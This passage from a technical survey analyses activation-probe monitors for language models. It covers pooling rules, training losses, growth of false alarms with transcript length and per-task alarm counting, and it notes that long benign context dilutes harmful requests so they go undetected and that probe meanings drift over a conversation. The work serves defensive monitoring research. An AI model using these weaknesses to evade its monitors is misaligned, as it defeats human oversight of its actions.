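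Softmax pooling reduces dilution but doesn't prevent it. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 6 has a weight of $e^6$, or 403, before normalization, while a token of standard normal noise has an average weight of 1.65. Among 200 tokens, the high-scoring token gets 55% of the total weight and raises the response score to about 3.8, compared with about 1.0 for noise alone. Among 20,000 tokens, it gets 1.2% of the weight, and the response scores 1.06. A fixed threshold that flags the short response because of this token will miss the long one. A separate threshold for long responses helps only if their baselines are very stable, because the baseline variation of 0.2 considered earlier would hide a difference of 0.06.

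Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the scores. The probe has two sets of parameters, a query $q$ that determines how much a token counts and a value $v$ that determines what it counts for:

$$S_{\text{att}} = \sum_t w_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

Suppose training leads the probe to give the most weight to the ends of sentences, where the language model has processed the whole statement. In the car-park sentence, let $q \cdot h_t$ be 3 for the full stop and 0 for every other token, and let the values be the same token scores as before. The full stop then gets 74% of the weight, and the response scores −1.63. The word "emergency" still scores 3.0 but hardly affects the result.

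On the short high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used, attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, and softmax with a temperature of 5 was slightly ahead on the test data. The highest 40-token rolling mean showed the same pattern as the maximum and did worse overall than the mean.

An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value, and it adds their outputs together. The research group EleutherAI tested such probes on two small Gemma models and a large collection of text-classification datasets. Probes with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, but those with a single head gave mixed results. On a second group of datasets, where using only the last token worked better than mean pooling, attention probes also beat mean pooling but did not clearly beat the last token.

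Attention with a position setting can in principle do as well as the last token's score alone, because an extreme setting puts all the weight on that token. The noisy results suggest that training doesn't reliably find the best weights, even when the rule allows them.

### MultiMax and attention within windows

Attention weights still sum to one across the whole response, so thousands of irrelevant tokens can dilute a short signal. Kramár and colleagues designed two rules to avoid this. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, whose output is $y_t$.

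The first rule, MultiMax, takes the highest value for each head and adds the results:

$$S_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

If one head peaks at 2.0 on token 40 and another peaks at 1.5 on token 900, the response scores 3.5. The rule can therefore combine different kinds of evidence from distant parts of a response, and adding irrelevant text cannot lower the score.

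Irrelevant text can still raise the sum, because each head's maximum grows as the text gets longer. In the noise model, going from 200 to 20,000 tokens raises the sum over ten heads by about 13, so a fixed threshold works only for a narrow range of lengths. Kramár and colleagues' results on very long prompts show the same weakness, most severely with 20 heads.

The second rule computes attention weights only within short windows, and then takes the highest window result:

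$$S = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The defaults are ten heads and a window $w$ of ten tokens. Suppose nine tokens in a window each have a value of 0 and a raw weight of 1, and the tenth has a value of 4 and a raw weight of 9. The window scores 36/18, or 2, while a plain rolling mean would give 0.4. The learned weights let one informative token raise the window's score, and the window's length limits how many other tokens can dilute it.

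Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and tested it on prompts about cyberattacks. The last column shows the weighted error across all their test sets, including very long prompts. They used the same measure to choose thresholds.

| Rule | Harmless short coding prompts flagged | Short attack prompts missed | Weighted error |
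|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Moving average, linear probe | 1.01% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 15.31% | 5.35% |
| Attention within windows | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.64% |

In comparisons that resampled the training runs, attention within windows beat ordinary attention more than 99.6% of the time and both linear probes every time. The probes in the first two rows lack the small neural network that the others have, so their results don't isolate the effect of pooling.

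Training a probe with one pooling rule and scoring it with another had unpredictable effects. When scored with MultiMax, a probe trained with attention within windows had a weighted error of 2.50%, though with much wider error bars, while a probe trained with ordinary attention had an error of 21.93%.

### Learning from labels on whole texts

The simplest way to train with whole-text labels is to pool the token scores and compare only the pooled score with the label. The pooling rule then determines which tokens contribute to the gradient. With the mean, every token contributes. With the maximum, only the highest-scoring token does, and with the highest rolling mean, only the tokens in the highest-scoring window do. With softmax, most of the gradient comes from tokens that already score high.

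The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has to make a prediction at every position, because it monitors replies as the model writes them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compute a loss at each position and average the losses instead of the scores. They first smooth the token scores with a 16-token rolling mean, giving $\bar z_t$. The loss for the whole exchange is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

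Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe confidently predicts the wrong label. The temperature $\tau$ is 1.

The softmax weights help when a harmful exchange opens with harmless text. Suppose such an exchange has only two positions to score, with a smoothed score of −4 in the harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part. Against the label "harmful", the opening has a loss of 4.02 and the harmful part a loss of 0.05. With equal weights, almost all of the average loss would come from the opening, and training would push the probe to call harmless text harmful. With the softmax weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight and contributes about 0.004 to the loss, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless.

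The same two scores in an exchange labeled harmless produce a loss of about 3.05, because the mistaken score of 3 gets nearly all the weight. This fits how the probe is used, since one alarm at any position can stop a reply. Weighting by the score's absolute value would not work, because it would again penalize the probe for confidently scoring the opening as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both parts of the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain information about weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights missed the largest share of harmful exchanges. Adding either one reduced that share, and adding both reduced it the most. The full probe, which used activations from every layer, missed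 about 1.4%.

Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and worsened with much longer windows, as expected if harmful passages have a typical length. These experiments covered only one subject, and the best length probably differs for others.

A loss based on the highest smoothed score so far more closely resembles a live monitor, where an alarm stops everything after it. But the gradient then comes from only one position at a time, which can make training difficult. A version that moved gradually from ordinary predictions to the highest score so far was meant to fix this, but the softmax-weighted loss did better than both.

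After training, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token rolling mean to save memory. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the moving average because the rolling mean already worked well.

### Averaging the highest windows

Softmax weights can still concentrate on one short stretch of text, such as the name of a dangerous pathogen in a harmless question. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to make the probe depend on more evidence. They keep the 16-token rolling mean but replace the softmax-weighted loss with a loss on the average of the $K$ highest windows:

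$$S_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar z_t$$

The set $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the positions of the $K$ windows with the highest averages, and $K$ is 8. If those averages were 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text would score their mean, 1.75.

The formula allows these windows to overlap, so they may not provide eight separate pieces of evidence. Suppose one token scores 32 and all the others score 0. The token falls within 16 windows, each of which averages 2, so the eight highest also average 2. A passage of 16 tokens that score 2 each has the same total but gets only 1.75, because neighboring windows cover only part of it. Averaging the eight highest windows therefore adds no protection against a lone spike beyond that from dividing by 16 within each window. The benefit of using eight windows may lie in training, where each correction reaches at least 23 tokens,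 the span of eight adjacent windows.

He and colleagues also penalize uneven scores in harmless texts. They give each window a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and compute the weighted variance of the window scores:

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the weighted mean. The training loss adds 0.01 times $V$ for harmless texts and nothing for harmful ones. If a harmless text has 84 windows at −2 and 16 windows at 2, $V$ is about 3.6, whereas it would be zero if all the scores were equal. $V$ does not depend on the order of the windows, so the penalty discourages high scores that stand out from the rest whether or not they are adjacent.

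The penalty does not apply to harmful texts because their evidence can legitimately be uneven, with a request in one place and further details in another. When He and colleagues applied it to every text in their chemistry experiments, performance fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points on all three models they tested.

The largest gains came on two biology test sets. The table gives the logarithmic AUROC for low false-alarm rates introduced earlier, multiplied by 100.

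| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling mean with softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| The same with variance penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Eight highest windows with variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain comes from changing the pooling rule, and the penalty adds two to three points. Averaging four or 16 windows did worse than averaging eight.

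He and colleagues' main claim is a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. They also report a 16.80% improvement in logarithmic AUROC, from 65.35 to 82.15, which must be in points because the relative gain would be 25.7%. The recall figure is therefore probably in points too, which would be a very large improvement. This reading is uncertain because the recall values appear only in a chart, and the same passage reports a 31.2% reduction in the remaining AUROC error, which is relative.

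Much of the biology gain comes from one test set, a collection of conversations that He and colleagues assembled. On Qwen, the reported averages imply a rise from about 35 to 67 on this set, compared with 87 to 94 on the other. On Gemma, ordinary softmax pooling scored 73.1 on the set they assembled, almost the same as the new method's 74.0.

The gains in chemistry were smaller. The results for individual datasets average to a gain of 2.8 points on Llama and Qwen and 1.7 on Gemma, although the main text gives 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6. Chemistry results improved more, by 6.6 to 12 points, when the probes read the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers instead of the running total that passes between layers.

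The texts in McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes test sets average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 in the biology and chemistry data. On these shorter texts, the new method beat the softmax-weighted loss by only 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3 points on the three models, and on one set of medical records it lost by 5 to 6 points on every model. Averaged over the six sets, a plain mean probe did slightly better than the new method on all three models, and an attention probe did better still.

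He and colleagues suggest that short texts give the probe less chance to detect sustained intent, and that the labels for high stakes are vaguer. Length and subject changed together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The results still suggest that averaging the highest windows is a poor default for short texts whose meaning depends on the whole context.

### Repeated evidence and single tokens

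Rules that require evidence from several tokens are most useful when harmless text contains words that the probe scores highly. In an earlier example, one harmless token in 10,000 scored around 8, so the threshold for the maximum had to be about 8. With a 20-token window, such a word raises the average by 0.4, or 1.8 standard deviations, which is only half of what is needed to cross the threshold in a 200-token response. False alarms rise from 1% to about 1.3%, and a slightly higher threshold brings them back to 1%. The monitor still detects the 20-token passage almost every time.

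He and colleagues tested this kind of resistance with 448 harmless prompts, each containing a term associated with biological weapons in a setting such as a crossword clue or a typing correction. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method's AUROC was higher than that of the softmax-weighted loss by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. It did poorly on professional conversations full of technical terms, because the harmless text supplies repeated evidence.

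But the same averaging also hides a behavior that shows at only one token, such as giving a wrong date. Averaged over a 20-token window, a harmful token that scores 6 looks much like a harmless word that scores 8, and neither raises an alarm.

An operator who needs to catch both kinds of signal can run both the maximum and a rolling mean, and allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per response. In the original noise model, without striking words, this lowers recall for the single token only from 98% to 97% at 200 tokens, and from 87% to 84% at 20,000. Recall for the passage stays near 100% at both lengths. But if striking words are common in harmless text, the maximum needs such a high threshold that adding it catches few additional single-token cases.

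## How false alarms grow with transcript length

The worked examples so far used a separate threshold for each length of text. In practice, an operator may set one threshold using short texts and apply it to transcripts of every length. If a single score above that threshold raises an alarm, a longer transcript has more chances to trigger a false one.

### The any-alarm rate

Let $p$ be the probability that one harmless token scores above the threshold. The token stays below it with probability $1-p$. If the scores are independent, all $n$ tokens stay below it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the any-alarm rate is

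$$P(\text{any alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.0001, or one false alarm in 10,000 tokens. A harmless response of 500 tokens raises no alarm with probability $0.9999^{500}$, which is 0.951, so its any-alarm rate is about 5%. At 50,000 tokens, the probability of no alarm is 0.007, so the any-alarm rate is above 99%.

Real token scores are not independent. Gao gives bounds that hold under any kind of dependence, provided every token has the same $p$:

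$$p \;\le\; P(\text{any alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, np)$$

The any-alarm rate is between $p$ and $np$. It is at least $p$ because an alarm at the first token counts as an alarm for the transcript. It is at most $np$ because transcripts contain $np$ token alarms on average, and every transcript with an alarm contains at least one. The rate equals $p$ if the tokens of a transcript always cross the threshold together, and $np$ if no transcript ever contains more than one alarm.

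More realistically, suppose that the scores in each run of 50 tokens either all cross the threshold or all stay below it. A 500-token response then contains ten independent scores, and a 50,000-token transcript contains 1,000. The table compares this case with independent token scores and with the two bounds, all at $p = 0.0001$.

| Length (tokens) | Lower bound | Runs of 50 | Independent scores | Upper bound |
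|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 39% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

At 50,000 tokens, the bounds allow almost any false-alarm rate per transcript, so an operator can infer very little about it from the per-token rate alone.

### The effective number of tests

The average number of token alarms doesn't depend on how the scores are correlated. At 50,000 tokens it is five per transcript in both the independent case and the case with runs. With independent scores, nearly every transcript gets a few alarms. With runs of 50, nine transcripts in ten get none and the others get about 52 each. In general,

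$$P(\text{any alarm}) = \frac{np}{\text{average number of alarms in transcripts that have any}}$$

The effective number of tests expresses this clustering as a count. It is the number $m$ of independent scores that would produce the same any-alarm rate $R$:

$$m = \frac{\ln(1-R)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In the example with runs, $m$ is 10 for the short response and 1,000 for the long transcript. An operator can also compute $m$ from measurements. If 2% of harmless 50,000-token transcripts raise an alarm and $p$ is 0.0001, then $m$ is about 202, or about one independent test for every 250 tokens.

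Geneticists face the same problem when they test thousands of neighboring, correlated DNA markers. *Selecting predictive biomarkers from genomic data* defines the effective number of tests as the number of independent tests that would need the same critical value as the correlated ones. The same definition applies to a maximum score, where the critical value is the threshold that holds the any-alarm rate at a chosen level. Correlation made little difference in that study, where simulations put the effective number at 13,700 for 14,594 tests. The reduction may be far larger for neighboring tokens, but an operator has to measure it.

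The statistics of extreme values provides another way to estimate it. For a sequence whose statistical behavior stays the same throughout, the extremal index $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the highest values cluster. According to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020), the maximum of $n$ dependent values grows like the maximum of $\theta n$ independent ones, and values above a high threshold come in clusters with an average size of $1/\theta$. For long transcripts and small $p$, this gives

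$$P(\text{any alarm}) \approx 1 - e^{-\theta n p}$$

For runs of 50, $\theta$ is 1/50. At 50,000 tokens, the exponent is −0.1 and the rate is 9.5%, as in the table.

An operator can estimate $\theta$ by counting clusters of high scores in harmless transcripts. In the runs estimator, which *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes, a cluster begins when a score crosses the threshold and ends after a fixed number of consecutive scores below it. The estimate is the number of clusters divided by the number of scores above the threshold. If 400 scores above the threshold fall into 16 clusters, $\theta$ is 0.04, and a 50,000-token transcript is equivalent to 2,000 independent tests. At a $p$ of 0.0001, its any-alarm rate would be about 18%. The estimate depends on how many consecutive low scores the operator requires to end a cluster, since a larger number merges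 clusters that a smaller one would count separately.

The effective number of independent scores also depends on the threshold. Correlated scores need not cluster at very high thresholds, and *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) notes that some dependent sequences have an extremal index of 1, the same as independent ones. Normally distributed scores can behave this way. If neighboring scores of this kind have a correlation of 0.9 and one crosses a threshold that one score in 10,000 exceeds, the next also crosses it about 36% of the time. At a threshold that one score in a million exceeds, this falls to about 26%, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. An effective number measured at a low threshold, where alarms are plentiful, can therefore be too small for the higher threshold the operator uses.

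When a transcript moves from conversation to source code to server logs, its scores don't behave the same way throughout. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* cites earlier work on how hard it is even to define the extremal index for sequences whose behavior changes in this way. For an agent transcript, it is safer to count how many complete harmless transcripts raise an alarm than to extrapolate from an index.

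### What the formula leaves out

False alarms can increase with length for three reasons. A longer transcript has more tokens that can score high by chance. Its material is also more varied, so it is more likely to include a harmless passage about the subject the probe is meant to detect. Finally, its later activations may drift away from those in the training data. The formula covers only the first reason, because it assumes that every token in every transcript has the same probability $p$ of a false alarm. Adjusting for correlation between tokens changes the effective number of independent tokens, but still assumes a constant $p$.

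False alarms are not independent across sections of a transcript when harmless passages about the target subject cluster in certain transcripts. Suppose a probe for cyberattacks monitors coding agents, and 5% of projects involve security work. Each 1,000-token section from those projects has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, and sections from other projects never raise one. The false-alarm rate for one-section transcripts is then 1%. If sections were independent, the rate for 50-section transcripts would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. The true rate is about 5%, because almost every security transcript of that length raises a false alarm and no other transcript does. Making transcripts even longer barely raises the overall rate, but engineers on security projects would still get false alarms constantly.

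The formula can also predict too few false alarms. An agent may start printing server logs only after working for a long time, so the short transcripts used to set the threshold contain no logs. If the last 10,000 tokens of the earlier 50,000-token transcript with runs of 50 are logs that raise false alarms at ten times the usual rate, the any-alarm rate rises from 9.5% to 24%.

Adding harmless text can also remove false alarms. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, on prompts with retrieved documents added. With five harmless documents, the guardrails for user prompts changed their classification of about 14% of safe queries. On average, a third of those changes created a false alarm and the rest removed one. The study suggests that harmless encyclopedia text biases guardrails towards classifying prompts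 as safe, which also makes them miss unsafe requests.

In a larger experiment with similar results, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short safe and unsafe samples inside Wikipedia text, at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, and tested 15 guardrail configurations. From the shortest length to the longest, the share of unsafe samples detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, and the false-alarm rate on safe samples fell by 1.3 points. The false-alarm rate rose in only four configurations. These four produced unreadable output on 6.5% to 40% of the longest texts, and unreadable output on a safe sample counted as a false alarm. In the other 11 configurations, the rate fell by 7.9 points on average.

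These guardrails give one verdict at the end of the text, so they have no maximum score that rises as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the effect of varied content by discarding every Wikipedia passage that any guardrail in a filtering set had flagged. Their result shows that length alone need not produce false alarms, but not that a monitor taking the highest of 30,000 token scores would avoid them on ordinary text.

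### Activations that drift

Most probes are trained on short texts, and activations at the 50,000th token may have a different average from those at the 50th. Even a small shift in scores can change the false-alarm rate substantially, because alarms come from the tail of the distribution. Suppose scores are normally distributed and move together in runs of 50 tokens, and the threshold gives a $p$ of 0.0001 on short text. If every score after the first 500 tokens is half a standard deviation higher, the any-alarm rate at 50,000 tokens rises from 9.5% to 47%. An equal shift downward reduces it to 1.3%, but the probe also misses more of the behavior it should detect.

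The direction a probe reads can even reverse its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, then appended questions and scored both possible answers to each. The probe still classified basic science questions correctly. On questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it scored the answers labeled false as more factual than those labeled true, so a lie detector built on it would flag true answers to those questions.

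Lampinen and colleagues chose conversations that involved role-play or manipulation, so their results don't estimate how much drift occurs in ordinary use. They show that drift depends on content as well as position. The reversal also appeared when the model only read a script that another model had written, but a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. A correction based only on the token's position would miss these content-dependent changes.

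Evidence on length itself is less direct. *LongGuard* includes a control in which copies of an unsafe sample fill the whole text, leaving no harmless text to dilute it. Detection still fell from 85% at the shortest length to 68% at the longest, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% for samples placed in Wikipedia text. Dilution therefore can't be the only cause, and Chen and colleagues suggest that limits on context length and on how models encode positions also contribute. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that token-level probes trained on short answers trailed probes trained on long ones by about 0.10 AUROC when tested on long text. More short training examples didn't close the gap. The long answers also differ from the short ones in style and content, so length may explain only part of the gap.

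An operator can separate drift from content by scoring the same harmless passage on its own and again after a long stretch of unrelated text. Because the passage is identical, a systematic difference in its token scores comes from the context before it.

### False alarms at 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran the most extreme published test of how length affects probes. They chose each threshold using only short prompts, which were cyberattack requests and harmless prompts unrelated to coding. They then tested the probes on harmless coding requests from user traffic, first as short prompts and then embedded in very long ones. To build a long prompt, they had Gemini name GitHub repositories related to the request, kept those with permissive licenses, and put the code before or after the request. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they placed a harmful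 request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The table shows results for five of their probes, none of which saw a long prompt in training.

| Probe | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Moving average, linear | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
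| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The mean and attention probes average over the whole prompt, so the added code dilutes the harmful request almost completely. Their low false-alarm rates are of little value because they rarely flag any prompt of this length. The moving average and MultiMax keep the highest scores and detect nearly every attack, but they also flag far more harmless prompts. Attention within windows does well at both detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

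The test set contained 812 harmless long prompts, so some of these differences rest on few cases. Attention within windows flagged ten of them. If its false-alarm rate were still the 0.7% measured on short prompts, it would flag ten or more about 6% of the time, so the rate may not have risen at all. The number of long attacks is less clear. The miss rates in the table all match whole numbers of misses out of 231, such as 7 for attention within windows, but the appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test split, with 436 left after overlaps with the training data were removed. If there were 231, the true miss rate for attention within windows could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

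The effective number of tests shows how far the results are from independence. If one short prompt counts as a single test, a long prompt counts as about 14 for the moving average, whose false-alarm rate is 1.01% on short prompts and 13.55% on long ones. For attention within windows, a long prompt counts as fewer than two tests. Kramár and colleagues don't report the average length of the short prompts, but if it was 1,000 tokens, the long ones were 900 times longer. If the tests had been independent, both probes would then have flagged more than 99% of the harmless long prompts.

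They also report results for stricter thresholds, chosen with less weight on missed attacks. With these, the moving average flagged 0.35% of short prompts and 4.19% of long ones, so a long prompt was about as likely to cause a false alarm as 12 short ones combined. For attention within windows, the rates were 0.21% and 0.37%, and the effective number was again just under two. The ratio changed little between the two thresholds, although the 0.37% rate corresponds to only three flagged prompts. The stricter thresholds also missed more long attacks: 9.96% instead of 3.03% for attention within windows, and 4.76% instead of 1.73% for the moving average.

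This calculation works for rules that take a maximum over positions, but not for MultiMax, which adds up the maxima from several heads. That sum can cross the threshold even when no head's score is unusual. The version with the default ten heads flagged 7.76% of the harmless long prompts, and the version with 20 flagged 82.14%. MultiMax results also varied widely between training runs, so the number of heads may not explain the whole difference.

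All three causes of growth could apply to these prompts. The code added many more scores and probably contained some security-related passages, and the probes weren't trained on such late positions. A large, general upward drift in linear scores is an unlikely explanation for the moving average's false alarms, because it would also have raised the mean, and the mean probe flagged fewer harmless prompts (0.5% instead of 1.05%). Chance peaks and alarming passages in the code remain possible explanations, but the study can't separate them. It also gives no results for intermediate lengths, which would show how the rates grow.

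The paper's text contradicts its own table. When introducing MultiMax, the paper says that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts", meaning alarms on harmless prompts. In the table, the attention probe flags none of the 812 harmless long prompts under either set of thresholds, and it misses 87.88% of the long attacks, or 92.21% under the stricter thresholds. The fourth version, the latest available, still contains both the statement and these numbers. The table is more credible, because two sets of results agree and dilution explains them. The paper later says that MultiMax prevents dilution when harmful content fills a small part of a long text, which would reduce missed attacks rather than false alarms.

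Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same texts also raised few false alarms at this length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged 0.2% of harmless long prompts but missed 55.41% of long attacks, compared with 11.37% of short ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.7% of the harmless long prompts and missed 6.06% of the long attacks. Like the guardrails in *LongGuard*, these models classify the whole text once, and with longer texts Flash Lite missed more attacks rather than raising more false alarms.

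### Training on long texts

The attention probe failed because of its training data as well as its pooling rule. When Kramár and colleagues trained it on long prompts too, its miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. Its false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 1.17% on harmless long prompts and from 0.3% to 0.6% on short ones. An attention probe can evidently learn to pick out a short request among hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens, but it doesn't learn this from short examples.

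Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations, and the full set of long training examples doesn't fit in the memory of the accelerators that train the probe. Kramár and colleagues had to build a custom system to keep moving activations in and out of that memory efficiently.

Attention within windows did nearly as well without any long training data. Its weighted error across all the test sets was 2.64%, against 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts, and the paper doesn't report whether that difference is statistically significant. The windowed probe is the better choice for anyone who trains many versions, because it costs less to train. For a company that trains one probe and runs it on millions of long transcripts, a 22-fold increase in a one-time training cost may be acceptable, especially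 if the transcripts contain material that never appears in short prompts. That argument depends on having long training texts that resemble the real transcripts, and prompts padded with public code may be a poor substitute for real agent transcripts.

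## Counting alarms per step, attempt or task

An agent works through a task in steps and may make several attempts at it. A monitor can raise an alarm on a step, an attempt or the whole task, and a false-alarm rate that looks low at one level can be many times higher at the next.

### The levels of an agent's work

Take an agent whose user wants to return a cabinet bought online and email the return label to a friend. Its work has five levels:

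- A token is the smallest unit that a probe scores.
- A step is one call to the language model, together with any tool call it produces and the result, such as looking up the order.
- A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and replying to it. It can contain several steps, although many papers use "turn" for a single step.
- An attempt is one complete run at the task. Papers also call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode.
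- A task is what the user wants done. It contains several attempts if the agent fails and starts again.

A monitor needs a pooling rule at each level above the token. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests two probes that each give one score per step. One reads only the last prompt token of each model call, and the other takes the highest score among the tokens of the agent's private reasoning. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that raises an alarm on a whole output as soon as any step crosses the threshold, which is equivalent to applying the threshold to the highest step score.

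Suppose the agent makes two attempts, with step scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in one and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in the other. If the monitor takes the maximum over the steps in each attempt and then over the attempts, the task scores 0.9. If it averages the steps within each attempt and then takes the higher average, the task scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first rule raises an alarm. If the monitor also scores each step by its highest token score, the task score is the highest token score in the task, so one unusual token is enough to raise an alarm.

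### Who pays for a false alarm

If an alarm stops the agent, the user loses the whole task, whichever step triggered it. If it calls in a reviewer, that person usually has to understand the task before judging the flagged step, so a second alarm in the same transcript takes much less work to review than the first. Gao therefore argues that false alarms burden operators per task or trajectory, while researchers usually validate monitors on dataset rows.

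An evaluation can score each action separately. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a probe for unauthorized actions flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of the critical actions that the agent had permission to take. If the probe flagged 10% of permitted critical actions, a harmless task contained five of them, and false alarms were independent, 41% of such tasks would raise at least one false alarm. The rate per action is the right one for deciding whether to block an action, but the operator can't tell from it alone how many tasks the monitor would interrupt.

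Other researchers count whole runs. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm when any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures recall as the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs that do. Both rates are based on runs, so readers can compare them directly.

### Ten attempts at the same task

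Gao audited monitors in four settings, each with its own unit. The first uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes inputs, and the second uses requests that a small Llama model may refuse. The third is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The fourth is ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent uses customer-management software in a browser.

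The table shows results for the monitor that combines a probe with text-based features. For the 5% and 10% settings, Gao chose thresholds on separate harmless units to keep the false-alarm rate per unit below those levels.

| Setting | Unit | AUROC per unit | Recall, 5% setting | Recall, 10% setting | Actual false-alarm rate, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Input | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
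| Refusals | Request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Security case | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Template | 0.871 | – | – | – |

ST-WebAgentBench has no recall figures because it had too few harmless templates to set either threshold. Its test set has 2,237 rows, one for each browser action, but only 28 templates with a harmless run. A test set with thousands of rows can therefore have too little data to estimate false alarms per template.

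In the AgentDojo setting, the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After the agent read a tool result containing hidden instructions, the monitor scored its next request to the model, before the agent acted on those instructions. Gao ran each security case ten times with different random seeds and labeled an attempt unsafe if the agent then carried out the attacker's instructions.

Each case gets two scores, one from its set of harmless attempts, $H$, and one from its set of unsafe attempts, $U$. If attempt $a$ scores $s_a$, they are

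$$\text{harmless score} = \max_{a \in H} s_a \qquad\quad \text{unsafe score} = \max_{a \in U} s_a$$

Gao's method counts a false alarm in a case if the highest-scoring harmless attempt crosses the threshold, and a detection if the highest-scoring unsafe attempt does. Suppose the threshold is 0.65, and a case's harmless attempts peak at 0.7 and its unsafe attempts at 0.6. Gao's method records a false alarm and a miss. A simpler count would record a correct detection, because the case contains an unsafe attempt and raised an alarm, even though a harmless attempt triggered it. Of the 82 test cases with scores, 31 contained both kinds of attempt.

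Gao uses the any-alarm formula to show how a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt grows when attempts are independent:

| Harmless attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per case with ten independent attempts, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per attempt. Real attempts at the same task share its instructions and much of their history, so their scores are probably correlated, which would make the rate per case grow more slowly as attempts are added. If each attempt has a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate per case for ten attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

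### What the AgentDojo test found

A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, the highest of any monitor on AgentDojo. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it detected none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so nearly every attempt in the test set scored below its thresholds.

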